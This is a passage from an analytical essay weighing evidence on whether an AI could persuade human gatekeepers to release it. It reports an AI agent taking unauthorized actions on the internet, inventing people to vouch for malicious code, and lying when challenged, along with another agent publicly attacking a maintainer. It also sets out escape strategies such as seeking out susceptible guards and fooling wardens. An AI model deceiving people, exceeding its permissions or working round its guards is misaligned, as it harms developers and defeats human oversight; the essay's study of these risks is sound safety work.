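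Both impressions could be accurate. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that the Vanderbilt team found 28 cases of psychosis linked to chatbot use among 215,712 people who had received mental health care there, or 0.013 percent. At that rate, a clinic with 1,000 patients would have about a one in eight chance of seeing any cases. Most such clinics would see none, while clinicians at a few would see two or three and understandably suspect a trend.

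Detailed studies of individual cases also rely on people who come forward. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyses 391,562 messages from the chat logs of only 19 people. The researchers found participants through advertisements, a support group and journalists, then left out logs that showed no sign of delusion.

All 19 participants treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. The researchers' selection partly produced this result, because treating a chatbot as sentient was among the signs of delusion they used to decide which logs to keep. Even a perfect sample of harmed users could show only how common the belief is among people who come to harm. Learning how many people with the belief come to harm would require also finding all the users who think their chatbot is conscious and are otherwise fine.

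### Measured rates

Companies can avoid the reporting problem because they have records of the conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The two groups may overlap. For heightened attachment, the company looked for signs such as exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

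Platformer calculated that, at 800 million weekly users, these shares amount to 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy bond. These totals should not be added from week to week, since many of the same people may reappear. Signs of psychosis or mania also appear in a smaller share of messages (0.01 percent) than of users (0.07 percent).

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and that a system looking for rare events will flag some people wrongly. Even a small error rate can greatly inflate the estimate. If only 0.01 percent of users showed signs of psychosis, and the system found all of them but also flagged 0.06 percent of everyone else, it would report 0.07 percent. Six out of seven of the people it flagged would be false alarms. The estimate also includes anyone who was already manic before opening ChatGPT, so it doesn't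 measure how many people a chatbot made ill.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring influence. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The potential to distort beliefs was rated severe in 0.076 percent of conversations, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information.

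The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had actually occurred. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it. In another 0.018 percent, the user had done something inconsistent with his values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets a message may not return to tell Claude. But the grading was approximate. The model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but this counts a "severe" from the model and a "moderate" from the human as agreement.

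The rate varies widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. Conversations about software made up roughly 40 percent of all use, and less than 1 percent of them had that potential. A billion conversations therefore contain far fewer than a billion real opportunities for persuasion, since a request like asking Claude to fix a spreadsheet formula offers very little opportunity for it.

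Hospital records offer a check from outside the companies. The Vanderbilt team searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 28 patients, 61 percent of whom were in their first episode of psychosis. But in most cases the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms. Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), a Russian article on the study, reports three cases in which the chatbot set off symptoms in a previously healthy person.

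A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whom a chatbot may have harmed, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026). That is about 0.07 percent, five times the Vanderbilt rate, but the Danish team also counted suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Søren Østergaard, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they were seeing only "the tip of the iceberg", because doctors there don't routinely ask about chatbots and the team could find only patients who happened to mention one.

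| Source | What the researchers counted | Share | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Includes people who were already ill, and false alarms |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Attachment need not lead to any act |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations in which the user seemed to adopt a false belief | 0.048% | Misses anything the user did not mention |
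| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations in which the user seemed to act against his own values | 0.018% | Depends largely on the user expressing regret |
| Vanderbilt, in Psychiatric News | Mental health patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use | 0.013% | One hospital; the rating system is not clinically validated |
| Danish records, in NR Times | Psychiatric patients whose notes suggest harm from a chatbot | About 0.07% | Doctors did not routinely ask |

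### The act that nobody has counted

None of these rates is an estimate of *p*, because none of the researchers counted people who acted for an AI's benefit. Most people in the table did not act for an AI's benefit. For example, if a man becomes convinced that his neighbours are spying on him and his chatbot agrees, he has come to harm but has done nothing to benefit the chatbot.

The rates are not even upper limits on *p*. A healthy person who calmly writes to OpenAI asking it to keep a model would appear in none of the rows unless his attachment was excessive. Many of the people who defended GPT-4o may have been like this.

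Sharma and colleagues describe a cluster of about 50 conversations in which users had adopted distorted beliefs, some of them about AI consciousness and corporate abuse. Users in the cluster cancelled subscriptions, wrote documents and prepared public announcements. But to protect privacy, the researchers saw only summaries, and the cluster's summary doesn't link particular acts to particular beliefs. The announcements, for example, might have been about AI rights or about property fraud, which the cluster also included.

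The 19 harmed users provide clearer examples, but they don't show how common such cases are. Many worried that a company would erase "their" chatbot, and some devised rituals and coded messages to carry its personality into new conversations. One believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and felt obliged to kill its employees. The researchers sorted messages into 28 categories, including one for users who treated the chatbot as a person with rights, but none for users who acted on its behalf.

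A company could measure *p* with the data it already has. It would need to define the acts in advance and then search a random sample of conversations for them, so that newspaper coverage didn't affect the count. In a sample of 1.5 million, it should expect about 15 cases if the rate is 1 in 100,000, and 0.15 if it is 1 in 10 million. These two rates produced identical headlines, but one week of conversations would probably be enough to tell them apart. If the search found no cases, the company could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 1 in 500,000.

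People would need to check the results by hand. A model that wrongly flagged only one conversation in 10,000 would produce 150 false alarms, ten times as many as the real cases in the first world. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* reports that when researchers checked 133 messages a model had flagged for violent thoughts, they agreed with it on only 82. The company would also need to ask some users about anything they did outside the chat and never mentioned in it.

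### Many users of one model

The formula for the probability of at least one case assumes that conversations are independent, but they aren't, partly because the same people keep coming back. The 19 harmed users had 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 each, and a user who already believes that his chatbot is conscious brings that belief to the next conversation.

More importantly, millions of users share one model, so they also share its faults. Suppose one model release in 100 has a flaw that leads the user to act for the chatbot in one conversation in 1,000, and the other 99 releases never have this effect. Averaged over releases, *p* is 1 in 100,000, so a billion conversations per release produce 10,000 cases on average. But all the cases come from the flawed release, which produces a million. The chance that a given release produces at least one case is therefore 1 percent, whereas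 the formula for independent conversations gives near certainty.

So past rates are a poor guide to the next model. A company could observe a billion harmless conversations, release an update, and have a million bad ones. Even a model that keeps the same name can change. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API version of a chatbot twice, two months apart, its behaviour had completely reversed.

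A large number of cases is also less impressive if many of them result from the same fault. Of the chats in the 19 users' logs, 81 percent were with GPT-4o, and 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases appeared after that model's release in May 2024. Most of these cases could therefore have one cause. But these figures are weaker evidence of that than they seem, because GPT-4o was the model most ChatGPT users had, the period after its release makes up more than half of the time the Vanderbilt team searched, and chatbot use was growing throughout.

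Yudkowsky's games have the same problem on a smaller scale, since he played the AI party in all five. We can learn a little from them about how gatekeepers differ, but we can't use them to compare AI parties.

### Users with little reason to resist

Most users have nothing obvious to lose by agreeing with a chatbot. If someone asks whether his former girlfriend still loves him and the chatbot says yes, it is pleasant to agree. Sharma and colleagues found that users whose beliefs were at risk usually sought validation and built on it, and rarely tested whether it was true. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average.

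A success rate among such users mostly measures how often chatbots tell willing people what they want to hear. The same study offers slight evidence that users become warier when they have to act. They pushed back more often when Claude directed their actions than when it judged right and wrong for them, though still not often.

Even so, some users in the cluster of false beliefs suffered serious harm. They lost money, damaged relationships and got into legal trouble. But these harms came later, and people aren't made more careful by harm they don't foresee. The guard of a dangerous AI, by contrast, would hear about the danger on the first day.

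Low stakes could also make *p* too low as a guide to what an AI could achieve. Users ignore much of what chatbots write because nothing depends on it, but an AI that could offer a guard something he badly wanted would have his full attention.

### What would have happened anyway

Some of the users who came to harm would have done so without a chatbot. The Danish researchers acknowledge that their patients might have got worse regardless. At Vanderbilt, another 28 patients had psychotic delusions about AI, but there was no evidence that they had used it. Delusions have long incorporated the technology of the day. A classic psychiatric paper of 1919 described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them.

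The net number of people a chatbot harms is therefore *N* times the difference between the rate of symptoms with it and the rate without it. If 70 users in 100,000 show symptoms and 65 would have shown them anyway, the chatbot accounts for a net 5 cases. It might have harmed 10 people and protected 5 others who would have become ill without it.

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the meaning of "without it" is less obvious than it sounds. He discusses experiments in which people talked to an AI about a real conflict in their lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. But in one of the experiments, the researchers told the non-sycophantic AI to regard the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Few people would otherwise have taken their troubles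 to an adviser like that. They might have called a friend, who could easily have flattered them more than the chatbot did.

In another experiment Tappin describes, talking to GPT-3 for 15 minutes reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to an anonymous stranger online for the same time. Watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts did not reduce it. So a chatbot may look helpful or useless depending on what it replaced, and nobody has good data on what chatbots replace for most people.

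Randomized trials can supply the comparison, but are far too small to detect rare events. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. The trial varied whether people typed or used one of two kinds of voice, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this may be because lonelier people chose to use it more.

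Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how its participants would have fared without one. If one user in 10,000 became deluded, the expected number of cases in a trial of 981 people would be 0.1, so a finding of no average effect doesn't rule out disaster for a very small number of people.

This problem matters more for measuring harm to people than for measuring what an AI gains. Suppose a lonely man would have joined a sect if he had never used GPT-4o. Then the chatbot may not have made his life worse, and a study of harm should not count him. But the sect would not have asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o running, so the model still gained a defender. His case supports the possibility claim only if he would not have acted for the model had its conversation been less persuasive.

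### The most susceptible person

Whether one case in a million matters depends on how many people can do what the AI needs. Any user can publish a persona's text, so the AI would need to persuade only the most susceptible of all its users. Very few people can copy a model's weights. If 300 people at a company could do it, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being persuadable, the chance that at least one of them was persuadable would be about 3 percent. Hundreds of millions of other users, including very devoted ones, would not raise that chance because they couldn't copy the weights.

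The AI's chance of escaping also depends on whether it can choose whom to approach. Suppose exactly one of the 300 would give in. If the company assigns the AI a guard at random, it has a 1 in 300 chance of getting that person. If it can talk to all of them, it will eventually reach that person, unless a guard who refuses reports it first. Today's chatbots don't run that risk when they fail, because a user who isn't persuaded just closes the window.

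It could reduce that risk by identifying susceptible people before asking for anything. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to grade how vulnerable, attached and deferential users were from single conversations, and distortion was more common among those with higher grades. An AI looking for a helper could assess people in much the same way, and although it might often be wrong, it would need to find only one person who would help.

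If the AI can't choose whom it talks to, the risk depends on the share of guards who would give in, and the laboratory can influence that share by choosing the guards. A good screening test might remove most of the people who would give in. But people who volunteer for such a job, as Lemoine volunteered to test LaMDA, may be unusually interested in AI and perhaps unusually ready to sympathize with one.

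Screening guards when they are hired also misses later changes. About one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. A guard who was steady when he was hired may later have a crisis too. Small daily risks also add up. A guard with a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving in on any working day would have about a 5 percent chance of giving in at least once over 5,000 working days, or roughly twenty years.

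Requiring two guards to agree helps if their weaknesses are different. If each independently has a 1 in 100 chance of giving in, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. But they would be guarding the same AI, probably after the same training. If any argument that persuades one also persuades the other, the chance that both give in is still 1 in 100.

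## Studies and incidents that put the missing parts back

Several recent experiments and two incidents fall between the AI-box wager and the chatbot episodes. In the experiments, researchers gave an AI a target or presented a rule as the AI's, then counted how many people complied. None of those people had resolved to refuse. In both incidents, volunteers who had the power to accept or reject an AI agent's code rejected it.

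### An assigned aim, but no guard

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, describe four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to discuss it by text with an AI or a human, who argued for the proposal regardless of the participant's view. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

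The table shows how far each group of humans moved people compared with the control group, and how much further the AIs moved them.

| Human persuaders | Experience | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None required | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
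| 56 elite debaters | At least a semifinal in a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had good reason to try because they were competing for a top prize of £1,000. They chose the issues themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The coaching tool then let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

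The AIs' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. A laboratory could therefore weaken an AI's persuasion by slowing its channel to the guard, but the slowed AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

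Sycophancy alone could not explain these results. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans. A chatbot that just agreed with its users would have confirmed their opposition. But these people had only marked a position on a scale a few minutes earlier. Nobody had asked them to defend it, and they lost nothing by changing it.

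The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had told to explain what individual gifts achieve. Others talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

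This is almost exactly the kind of evidence the steering claim needs, with a target fixed in advance and a comparison group that had an unrelated conversation. It supports the claim well for small, agreeable acts. Few people object to a children's charity, and nobody had to give up more than a pound. The researchers also chose the strategy from earlier work, so Claude worded the appeal but did not have to work out what would persuade people.

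Participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI, whereas a gatekeeper does. This difference may matter less than expected. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But the readers in that research had no reason to think the AI was dangerous.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AIs' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. This fading gives little protection to someone guarding an AI, because the AI needs him to act only once. It suggests having the guard confirm his decision after a delay, though the follow-up does not show how much persuasion wears off in a day or a week.

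### A hidden aim and a warning

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, gave an AI hidden aims that conflicted with participants' interests. Each of 120 people discussed four decisions with an AI: which of two candidates to hire, which of three funds to invest in, whether to present a bold or a safe business strategy, and what access to give a coding assistant. In two of the discussions, the AI secretly tried to steer the participant towards a particular answer, such as the weaker candidate or a poor fund that paid the broker a high fee. In the other two, it helped without a hidden aim, so that participants would not learn to expect manipulation.

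The coding assistant's hidden goal was to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder. Granting that permission is the closest act in these experiments to letting the AI out of the box, because the AI is trying to get something the user controls and can refuse. But people give programs access to their files all the time, so participants had no particular reason to start out intending to refuse.

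Across the four decisions, people working alone with the adversarial AI chose the option it was steering them toward 65.4 percent of the time. The AI did not cause all of those choices. People choosing at random would hire the weaker of two candidates half the time and pick the AI's preferred fund out of three a third of the time.

Other participants had a "warden", a less capable model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. It could not block anything, and participants could ignore it. With the warden present, the adversary's success rate fell to 30.4 percent. The drop was 39 percentage points for file access and 19 for hiring, though the hiring drop might have been chance. The warden also made people less likely to follow an honest AI's good advice, by 8.6 percentage points on average, so some of the improvement came from general suspicion.

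The participants with a warden were a little more like gatekeepers than the others, because an adviser told them when the AI might be manipulating them. They still went along with the AI three times in ten. That is a reason to doubt that warnings alone would protect a gatekeeper, but it is weak evidence about one who has resolved to refuse. These participants had come to choose between options, and some of them would have chosen the AI's option without any persuasion.

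The warden's success also casts some doubt on how well the wager represents a real laboratory. A gatekeeper in the wager is not allowed to consult anyone. If a simple adviser can more than halve an AI's success rate, a guard with access to one might resist arguments that would persuade him if he were alone. In simulations where language models played the people, even wardens much weaker than the adversary helped, although models may not respond to warnings as people do.

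The researchers also tested whether an AI persuades better when it has information about its target. Each participant talked to the adversary twice, and for one of those conversations the researchers gave it the participant's personality scores and answers to questions about programming, investing and chatbots. This did not reliably make the adversary more persuasive, but a short questionnaire contains far less about a person than the old chat logs that Datawitch thought a real AI might read. The study also had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect.

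### An instruction from a machine

An AI might also get its way by telling people what to do. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI versus humans as authority figures*, tested whether people would follow an AI's rule at their own expense. They showed 977 Americans 20 coins, each worth ten cents. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button to save the rest. The rule was not to press it until a minus sign changed to a plus, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and obeying it helped no one.

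The researchers told about half the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and told the rest that another user of the recruitment site had chosen it. Of those told it was ChatGPT, 64.3 percent obeyed, compared with 63.9 percent of the others. The researchers had expected people to obey the human more often.

This experiment has a clear act and many trials but no persuasion, because ChatGPT never spoke to the participants. The researchers had asked it 100 times whether it would impose the rule, and it had answered yes 45 times. They then passed the rule on in their own instructions, so participants may have felt they were obeying the researchers. Obeying also cost participants less than it seemed to, because the coins counted towards their pay only if a random draw picked that task from among four.

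The result suggests that people don't automatically resist an instruction because it comes from a machine. But participants obeyed the human's rule just as often, and a guard would normally have a human rule against release. The experiment never gave participants conflicting rules, so it doesn't show what a guard would do when an AI's instruction contradicts his employer's.

### The maintainer and the malicious code

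In open-source software, anyone can read the code and propose changes, but a maintainer decides which to accept. The maintainer therefore has a gatekeeper's power over one act, accepting a change. In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get a maintainer to use that power in its favour.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven models could find protected data in simulated computer networks. It gave them internet access and switched off filters that normally block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, in 10 of which an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions AISI counted.

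In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a public project. It had apparently mistaken the project for part of the test, according to AISI's technical report as quoted by Willison (2026). It invented people who vouched for the change, and it contacted the project's maintainers directly. When a member of the public objected, it denied the accusation and kept pressing. The effort lasted about a day and a half, and the maintainer refused.

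That member of the public was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas. He told Reuters, in a story NDTV ran as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his suspicions and then stood by his warning. The project's creator eventually rejected the change "for security reasons".

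AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but Demir had publicly warned everyone before the final rejection. Without that warning, the maintainer might still have caught it, or might have believed the invented reviewers. A gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment would have had no one like Demir to warn them. Demir also used a chatbot to get a second opinion on someone who was trying to mislead him, much as Wachowiak's participants used a warden.

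The case has a real guard, a single decisive act and an AI working towards a goal. But the AI already had internet access and was not asking to be let out. AISI stresses that it did not escape from its test environment. The maintainer had not specifically promised to resist an AI and had no warning that he was dealing with one. Demir thought he was arguing with a human. Still, a maintainer always has a reason to refuse malware, whoever sends it.

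This incident is much better evidence about aim than the GPT-4o protests. AISI reports that the agent deceived people to complete its task, though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. It chose its words to get particular people to do one particular thing, and changed its approach when someone challenged it. The Record notes that the AI deceptions the evaluation organization METR had documented earlier targeted automated graders rather than people.

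The test was partly to blame, because in some runs mistaken instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

In August AISI could not say how far the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. In October, after further analyses, AISI and Anthropic found that it had carried on after being told its targets were real, though it may not have believed this (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). When Anthropic replayed the situation with newer models, they began the same attack far less often, so the behaviour may not be typical of them.

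### The maintainer whom an agent attacked in public

The developer whom an agent attacked online in February 2026 was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, had proposed a small change to make the library faster. In a follow-up post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib required human involvement in new contributions to protect its volunteers' time. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it.

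He therefore had a rule to apply before the agent pressured him. In its article, the agent accused him of "gatekeeping" (quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*) and said he had rejected the code because of who wrote it. Shambaugh did not give in. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worthwhile, so the agent would have needed to overcome both their policy and their technical judgement.

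The article worked better on bystanders. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its article rather than to his account. This is only his impression of the people who chose to comment, and some of them may have already disliked the policy. But it suggests that an AI that fails to persuade a gatekeeper may still persuade people who can put pressure on him, as GPT-4o's users did on OpenAI. A test of a lone gatekeeper would miss this weakness.

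It is unclear how much of this the agent did on its own. According to a later post by Shambaugh, copied on Longterm Wiki, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment. That person kept the agent running for six days after the attack without explaining why. 404 Media also warned that people were exaggerating what such agents do, and that much of the activity on a supposed social network for them clearly came from humans.

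Shambaugh argued that it makes little difference whether someone told the agent to write the article, because the agent was willing to write it. He is right as far as a guard is concerned, since the pressure is the same either way. But the difference matters to anyone who cites the case as an AI's own attempt to change a human's mind, because if the operator ordered the attack, the agent had an assigned aim, like Claude in the charity experiment.

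### Two refusals are not many

The gatekeeper claim is that a committed person *can* be talked into releasing the AI, so no number of refusals refutes it. Refusals can only suggest that success is uncommon, and two refusals are weak evidence even for that. If this kind of pressure worked three times in four, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that both targets refused. It would take about 300 refusals in a row to be 95 percent confident that the success rate was below 1 percent.

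We also don't know how representative the two refusals are. AISI searched all 122 of its runs, so it is unlikely to have missed a similar attempt that succeeded. Elsewhere, a maintainer who accepts malicious code may never find out that he did, or who sent it. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code reaching matplotlib's volunteers. Most of it presumably arrives without any pressure on the reviewers, but nobody has counted how often they are pressured or how many give in.

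The agents argued with both maintainers in public, where other people could answer, rather than in a long private conversation like the wager's. The one that attacked Shambaugh used a method more likely to annoy him than to convince him. An AI that had two hours alone with either maintainer might have been more persuasive.

The refusals do count against a stronger view, that an AI agent capable of elaborate deception will succeed in manipulating ordinary people. Despite Mythos 5's considerable efforts, an alert student and a maintainer with no special training in resisting AI stopped it. But AISI warned that in several cases it came close to succeeding, and that the outcome depended on human vigilance. A policy like matplotlib's is more dependable because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing that something is wrong.

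### How to test committed gatekeepers

A proper test would combine a guard like the wager's with the random assignment and larger number of participants used in the experiments. Researchers could recruit system administrators, whose work already involves refusing people access, and give each one sole control of a button that releases the AI. Each would sign a promise not to press it and receive £1,000 for keeping it. As in the wager, pressing the button by accident or because of a trick would not count.

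The guard's belief that release is dangerous would be the hardest part to reproduce, because the researchers can't let a dangerous AI loose. They could give release a different real consequence. For example, pressing the button could cancel a £5,000 donation to a charity the guard chose, so that he would be protecting something other than his own pay.

Some guards would press the button out of boredom or curiosity, whatever the AI wrote. A comparison group should therefore talk for the same time to the same AI when it hasn't been told to seek release. The difference between the groups would show the effect of giving the AI that goal. A third group could talk to a skilled human persuader, which would show whether wins by human players like Yudkowsky are a fair guide to what an AI can do.

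Suppose 1 percent of guards would press the button after an ordinary conversation and 5 percent after talking to an AI trying to get out. The researchers would need about 280 guards in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At £1,000 per guard, the two groups would cost about £560,000. That is a lot for an experiment, but a government institute or a large AI company could afford it.

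The study should randomly assign how much each guard stands to lose (nothing, £100 or £1,000) and whether the guard signs a promise. This would separate the effects of stakes and conviction, which Yudkowsky's games could not do. If guards released the AI less often when they had more to lose, that would support Carl Shulman's view that an outside motive protects a gatekeeper. If a signed promise made no difference, a laboratory would know not to rely on one.

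Later rounds could add protections a real guard might have, such as a colleague to consult, a warden, a slower channel or a day's delay before the release takes effect. They should also include cases where the guard ought to open the box, perhaps because a supervisor has sent a valid order, since otherwise a guard who ignores everything would look ideal. Wachowiak and colleagues found that warnings make people reject some good advice, so a laboratory needs to know how much useful work its precautions would prevent.

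The wager allows the AI party to use unethical means, but an ethics board would not let the AI threaten or torment participants. Participants would also have to be free to leave, and the researchers would have to count leaving as a refusal to release the AI. Both conditions favour the guard, so a low release rate would not show that a guard was safe from a hostile AI, and a high rate would be more alarming than the same rate without those conditions.

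The researchers would probably keep most of the conversations private. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 examples but withheld the rest, partly because transcripts labeled with their results could help someone train a more persuasive model. Independent readers could still examine the new study's conversations in confidence, which nobody has been able to do with Yudkowsky's games. They should look in particular for guards who gave in because the AI argued that a release would make people take AI safety more seriously. That argument works only in an experiment, so those releases would need a separate count.

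## Which is stronger evidence, and for which claim

Nobody has run such a study, so the evidence about committed gatekeepers comes mainly from a few wagers. People who find these unconvincing often turn to the chatbot episodes instead. A likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, helps to compare the two. A ratio of 1 should change nobody's mind, while a ratio of 100 turns even odds into 100 to 1.

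### Three wins in five games

Suppose one person thinks a skilled human persuader can get 10 percent of committed gatekeepers to release the AI, and a sceptic thinks the figure is 1 percent. If each gatekeeper yields with probability *y*, independently of the others, the chance of exactly three wins in five games is 10*y*³(1 − *y*)², because the AI party's three wins can fall among the five games in ten ways. At 10 percent, the chance is 0.0081, or about one series in 120. At 1 percent, it is 0.0000098, or about one series in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 826 in favour of the 10 percent estimate.

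If there were nothing else to consider, Yudkowsky's record would be very strong evidence for the 10 percent figure. A sceptic who started at 100 to 1 against it would have to end up at about 8 to 1 in favour.

But the calculation assumes that every gatekeeper who reported a release had yielded to persuasion. Suppose that one game in five would end in a reported win for some other reason. The gatekeeper might not care about the result, might want to help the cause of AI safety, or might think that a release makes a better ending to the game. The chance of a reported win is then 0.2 + 0.8*y*, where *y* is the true yield rate. That is 28 percent if *y* is 10 percent and 20.8 percent if *y* is 1 percent. The probability of three wins in five is now 11.4 percent at the higher yield rate and 5.6 percent at the lower. The ratio drops to about 2, so the sceptic is still 50 to 1 against.

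These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. But the ratio falls steeply even if the other reasons are much rarer.

| Games that would end in a reported win for another reason | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 826 |
| 1 in 100 | 136 |
| 1 in 20 | 12 |
| 1 in 5 | 2 |

The ratio is this fragile because three wins would be a one-in-100,000 coincidence at a yield rate of 1 percent, so almost any other explanation, even an unlikely one, accounts for them better.

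The table also assumes that the chance of something else going wrong is independent from game to game, although Yudkowsky played in all five and drew his opponents from a small circle. If there were a one in five chance that a flaw in the whole series made gatekeepers release the AI 60 percent of the time, however hard they were to persuade, the ratio would be only about 1.1.

The gatekeeper claim is only that a committed person *can* be talked into release, so it is true at either yield rate, and one genuine win would establish it. The ratio measures how well the games distinguish a common weakness from a rare one, and people who discuss the games disagree about how much that distinction matters. One argued that a lock with a 1 percent chance of failing can never be more than 99 percent secure, whatever else surrounds it. Another replied that a laboratory can make escape attempts rarer,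 since a prisoner who expects punishment for failure may not try at odds of 100 to 1. The first answered that prisoners do try at such odds when they have no better option.

### Reasons other than persuasion

One game in five may also be too high a figure for other reasons. The danger was fictional, so a gatekeeper who was bored or curious about what would happen next could release the AI without harming anyone. Releasing it was also the only way to end the conversation in the first two hours without breaking the rules. An AI party who made those hours miserable could therefore win by wearing the gatekeeper down, whereas a real guard could leave the room without releasing the AI.

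The AI party might also have asked the gatekeeper only to *say* that he had let the AI out. A gatekeeper who would never have yielded to the AI's arguments might agree to this, for instance because he thought the public should take the danger more seriously. Yudkowsky denied this in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, writing that he had used no clever special trick and had "just" done it "the hard way". But a person who had made such an arrangement would probably deny it too.

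The players also selected themselves. Someone who volunteers to argue for hours about releasing an imaginary AI is probably interested in the subject and may not mind losing. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch says she could not imagine losing to someone of roughly her own abilities, but she explicitly excluded superintelligence from that claim. Letting Ra out therefore did not require her to change her mind about whether people can confine a real AI.

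Outsiders could check most of these possibilities if they could read the conversations. Yudkowsky kept them secret because he expected readers to insist that they would have held out, and the response to one later game suggests he was right. pinkgothic (2015) gave a long account of a win in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*. One reader recalled Yudkowsky's prediction, then wrote, in effect, that anyone worried about an unfriendly AI would never do what this gatekeeper had done.

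The reader may have been fooling himself, as Yudkowsky would expect, or he may have noticed a real difference between this gatekeeper and a frightened guard. Because the account was public, other people could judge for themselves. Secrecy helps prevent false confidence, but it also hides any good reason readers might have to be confident.

Another reason Yudkowsky gave for secrecy, apparently as a joke, was that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". If a single argument could persuade anyone, that would be an excellent reason to hide it. Tuxedage doubted that such an argument exists. He thought that each person has a different weakness and that the AI party's main job is to find it. If he is right, a published transcript would give away much less, though it would expose the gatekeeper's weakness.

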